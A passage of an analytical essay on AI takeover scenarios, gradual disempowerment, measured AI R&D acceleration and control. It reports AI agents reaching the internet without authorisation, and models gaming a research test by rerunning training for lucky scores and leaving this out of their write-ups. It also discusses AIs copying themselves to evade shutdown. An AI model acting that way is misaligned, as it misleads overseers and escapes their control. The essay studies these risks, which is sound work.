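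He still thought that a company with about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive lead. Christiano considered such a lead plausible for a major country but not for a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight a government, since it might gain control of one through lobbying and activism. If progress is continuous, the claim that a single leader would emerge therefore depends on how concentrated research is, and it is much weaker than Bostrom's version.

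A treacherous turn could still happen in a different form. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo described many powerful AI systems joining forces to overthrow human rule, as in a coup or a revolution. No single system would need to be far ahead of the others. People would probably still see weaker systems try to deceive them first, so this could happen only if they missed or ignored those warnings, or failed to fix the cause.

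### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that requires neither a sudden jump in AI capabilities nor a plan by AI systems to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three need human work to function. This dependence on human work is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

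Wages have made up about 60 percent of US economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI does the work, most of that money goes elsewhere. Governments also need people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and it could also use AI to replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order.

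No one has to intend any of this. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off but gradually lose their say in what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can no longer afford necessities.

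This version does not need the second premise, because society can drift away from human interests even if every AI system does what its operator asked. It depends much more on the third premise. If people remain necessary for a large part of the work, they keep their bargaining power and most of the mechanism fails. Speed matters less than in the original argument, though laws and institutions still have to adapt in time.

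The risk taxonomy *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate pathway. It is unintentional, involves many systems, and builds up from smaller disruptions until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Much of the work to prevent it would have to happen after developers release their systems, by managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

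### Warnings, repairs and rivals

Gradual progress also gives people advantages they would lose in an explosion. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, start from a view close to Chollet's. They distinguish intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems using technology and other means. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while techne has improved considerably and varies more from person to person. They infer that machines would overtake human techne over a prolonged transition, and that human organizations could control AI.

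A prolonged transition helps only if it lasts much longer than people need to find and fix faults. If each repair took several years, for example, ten years might allow only a few. If organizations also hand more and more of their decisions to AI during the transition, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people will gradually lose the means they were relying on to keep control.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the argument that people will have many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". Others point out that AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that people could refuse to automate it or to give AI access to weapons. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016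 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could obtain money and access by trading, persuasion and hacking, and could copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. This reply assumes an AI far beyond human ability, so it is weaker if progress is gradual and people first meet systems only slightly better than themselves. Their point about dependence applies better to gradual progress. Once AI runs power grids and financial networks, turning it off may do so much damage that people hesitate, even if the AI does not resist.

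They think intervening before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. The danger may be hard to recognise, because new abilities have surprised developers before and tools for looking inside AI systems can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement has also been difficult. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading lab paused. But one failed appeal is limited evidence about how governments would behave after a serious accident.

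A harder problem is whether people can rely on trial and error. A participant in the discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argues that people won't have to control a superintelligence unaided, because they can use AI slightly below human level to help control slightly stronger systems, then use those to help control the next generation. Yudkowsky later argued that gradual progress is of little help, because preventing a takeover has to work on the first try. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a version of this argument by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in which developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment must still hold under new conditions once it is.

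So no test can fully reproduce the situation that matters most, but the earlier tests still have some value. Methods that worked on the last system that could not take over are more likely to work on the first that could if the step between the two is small. In the discussion under *The Problem*, a defender of the essay accepted that slow, gradual progress would give research on controlling AI a better chance, but remained pessimistic that it would be enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of the steps, which depends on the ratio in the fourth premise.

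Continuous progress also makes it more likely that several AI systems will be about equally capable, and they might keep one another in check. That would make it harder for any one of them to take over, but it protects people only if some of the systems act on their behalf. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that a hundred agents pursuing a goal coherently together are little different in practice from one agent. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar doubt about checks between institutions. A government could tax AI companies and support people who have lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

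Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out organised opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that could slow or reverse the trend. People act on what they expect as well as what has already happened. A rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of AI could similarly produce political movements and new laws long before people lost their influence.

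Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But the tobacco example also supports Jedlička, since many countries eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's efforts. He makes a good case that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but he does not argue that the alternative would be safe. He thinks the worst disruptions may come from social conflict over AI and could begin before the most advanced systems exist.

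## The evidence: how fast AI is improving and whether it stays under control

Chollet's case and the worry about control both depend on how fast AI is improving. If bottlenecks were already holding the field back, recent measurements should show progress slowing. If AI's abilities grow faster than people can fix its faults, the fourth premise of the argument about control holds even without an intelligence explosion.

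### Telling fast growth from an explosion

The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of these figures, found that the horizon of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with 7 months in METR's original estimate. That is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold.

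Both rates are exponential. In an explosion, the doubling time would keep shrinking. If each doubling took half as long as the last, starting from 3.5 months, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 7 months. A single switch to a shorter doubling time is much weaker evidence of an explosion, because one new technique can cause it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, linked a speed-up in 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

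### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

A second speed-up seems to have followed in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks at the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

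The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for Anthropic's models, the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the results for public models alone could still be explained by an unchanged pace and a single jump.

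METR guessed that AI's own help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated how much help such an acceleration would take in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve partly through more training compute and partly through better algorithms. If each had supplied half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both research work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes nine times as much research work.

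Cotra's own range was four to nine times, which she then raised to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Chollet's bottlenecks would explain why making researchers ten times faster only doubles overall progress, but they have not prevented that doubling.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

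(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Quadrupling labour alone would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and compute would make it four times as fast. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This matters for the feedback loop because AI can write code almost instantly, but adding computing power takes money, chips and electricity.

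METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes this as an outlook for the next year. The finding bears directly on Chollet's case, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

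Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November, however, The News International reported that one of the lab's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

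Both companies may be right about themselves, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers lies between their figures. DeepMind's steady rise fits a continuing trend, which has been exponential on measures such as the time horizon. Anthropic's steeper rise could be a faster exponential or the start of an explosion, and one year of data is not enough to tell which. Neither result looks like the levelling off that Chollet described. However, a benchmark index has no natural unit, so a straight line on it does not show that ability grows linearly.

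### AI as an independent researcher

For the feedback loop to run without people, AI would have to carry out research from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent technique invented by people, which neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

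Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still could not match its result, so they had trouble carrying out the idea, not just finding one. The test covers a single technique, and one round of results cannot show whether growth is linear, exponential or explosive. But Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

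Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap between benchmarks and practice. None of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on its own work tasks. These results are compatible with METR's, because an assistant can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

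### How strong is the feedback loop?

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that even fully automated AI research would not cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Suppose, as in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, that each gain in ability leads, through better research, to a further gain k times as large. This loop sustains itself if k is at least 1. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, as this estimate suggests, k is 0.1 to 0.2. With k at 0.2, an initial gain of 1 brings further gains of 0.2, 0.04 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1.25. Progress could still be exponential, but only as long as people kept increasing computing power and other resources exponentially.

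Naam's reasons resemble Chollet's and Thorstad's. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, a claim that METR's assessment has since made harder to defend. But a doubled pace does not show that k is above 1, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still add to progress. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the estimate needs better data.

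A day after Naam's essay, more than 20 researchers published the intelligence-explosion warning mentioned at the start. Besides Hinton and Bengio, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. According to Stan, they wrote that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They also wrote that once AI reached expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

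Figures from Anthropic show that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. That share doubled about once a month, but two more doublings would take it past 100 percent, so its growth must soon slow whatever happens to AI's abilities. DeepMind's experience also suggests that having AI write a large share of the code doesn't guarantee faster progress.

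The warning about an explosion is therefore a forecast of what would happen after automation, and the figures do not yet test it. Others expect the change soon. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects it by 2030. Naam, Cotra and Patel agree that AI already helps improve AI, but they disagree about whether a vastly larger research workforce would outpace the growing difficulty of research, that is, whether p in the growth equation would be above 1.

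### Chollet's own yardstick

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests come closer to measuring intelligence as he defines it, as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisation's standard setup and 99.9 percent with a setup that preserves its reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so it has to rebuild from them whatever it worked out on earlier turns. The second setup also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

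The setup affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's setup even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Constantin also objects to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol used the standard setup. With the standard setup for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase.

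Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. It turned the games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. This is close to how Chollet described intelligence to Fridman, as turning experience into programs that work in new situations. But the action count leaves out the experience Astra gained in training, which Chollet's definition also takes into account.

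The scores cannot show whether progress is exponential or explosive, because a score capped at 100 percent must eventually flatten. The jump was also much less visible elsewhere. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis, another tester, gave Astra and Sol the same overall score of 61.

The result did affect Chollet's timetable. In March 2026 he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, around 2030. In September, according to Pixel Magazine, he said that progress was "twice as fast" as he had expected and brought his forecast forward. He was comparing progress with his expectations, whereas METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own earlier progress. His forecast is also about when AI will reach the human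 level. In his 2017 essay he already allowed for superhuman AI and denied only that it would set off an explosion, so an earlier date does not mean he has changed his mind about that.

### Control while capabilities are limited

Noah Smith, the blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that an intelligence explosion matters much in practice. In his introduction to the essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an explosion had happened. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suggests that the debate may be the wrong way to think about AI safety. For control, the more urgent question is whether people can detect and correct faults in the systems they already have.

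*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

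Reassurance based on AI models' limited capabilities gets weaker as the models improve. It also requires knowing how capable they are, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One reason is that models already score close to the maximum on many benchmarks.

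Gradual progress should at least give people warnings, but the public may not see them in full. In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version of the same document added that a speed-up of more than twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated from the document's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, just below the factor of 2 at which Anthropic's safety policy treats AI-driven progress as dramatically accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

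There have also been actual failures of control. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. Stan reported in September that OpenAI had since paused training of its most capable models. In a milder example, both models in Epoch AI's research test repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them better scores, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

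These cases support the second premise about control, that AI systems may pursue something their developers did not intend. They also show that people can still discover such behaviour and respond to it. They do not show how often it happens or whether more capable systems would behave worse. Better training might make it rarer, but more capable systems might hide it better, which would make a lack of visible incidents less reassuring.

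The faster AI improves, the less time engineers have to fix faults. By the formula given earlier, doubling the pace squares the factor by which ability grows during a repair, so a threefold gain becomes a ninefold one. This does not require an intelligence explosion.

The same AI tools might also speed up the repairs, depending partly on how much effort companies put into safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. The inflated results in Epoch AI's test suggest another difficulty. If people have to check everything an AI reports about its own research, they will also have to check its reports on repairs, which takes up some of the time the AI was meant to save.
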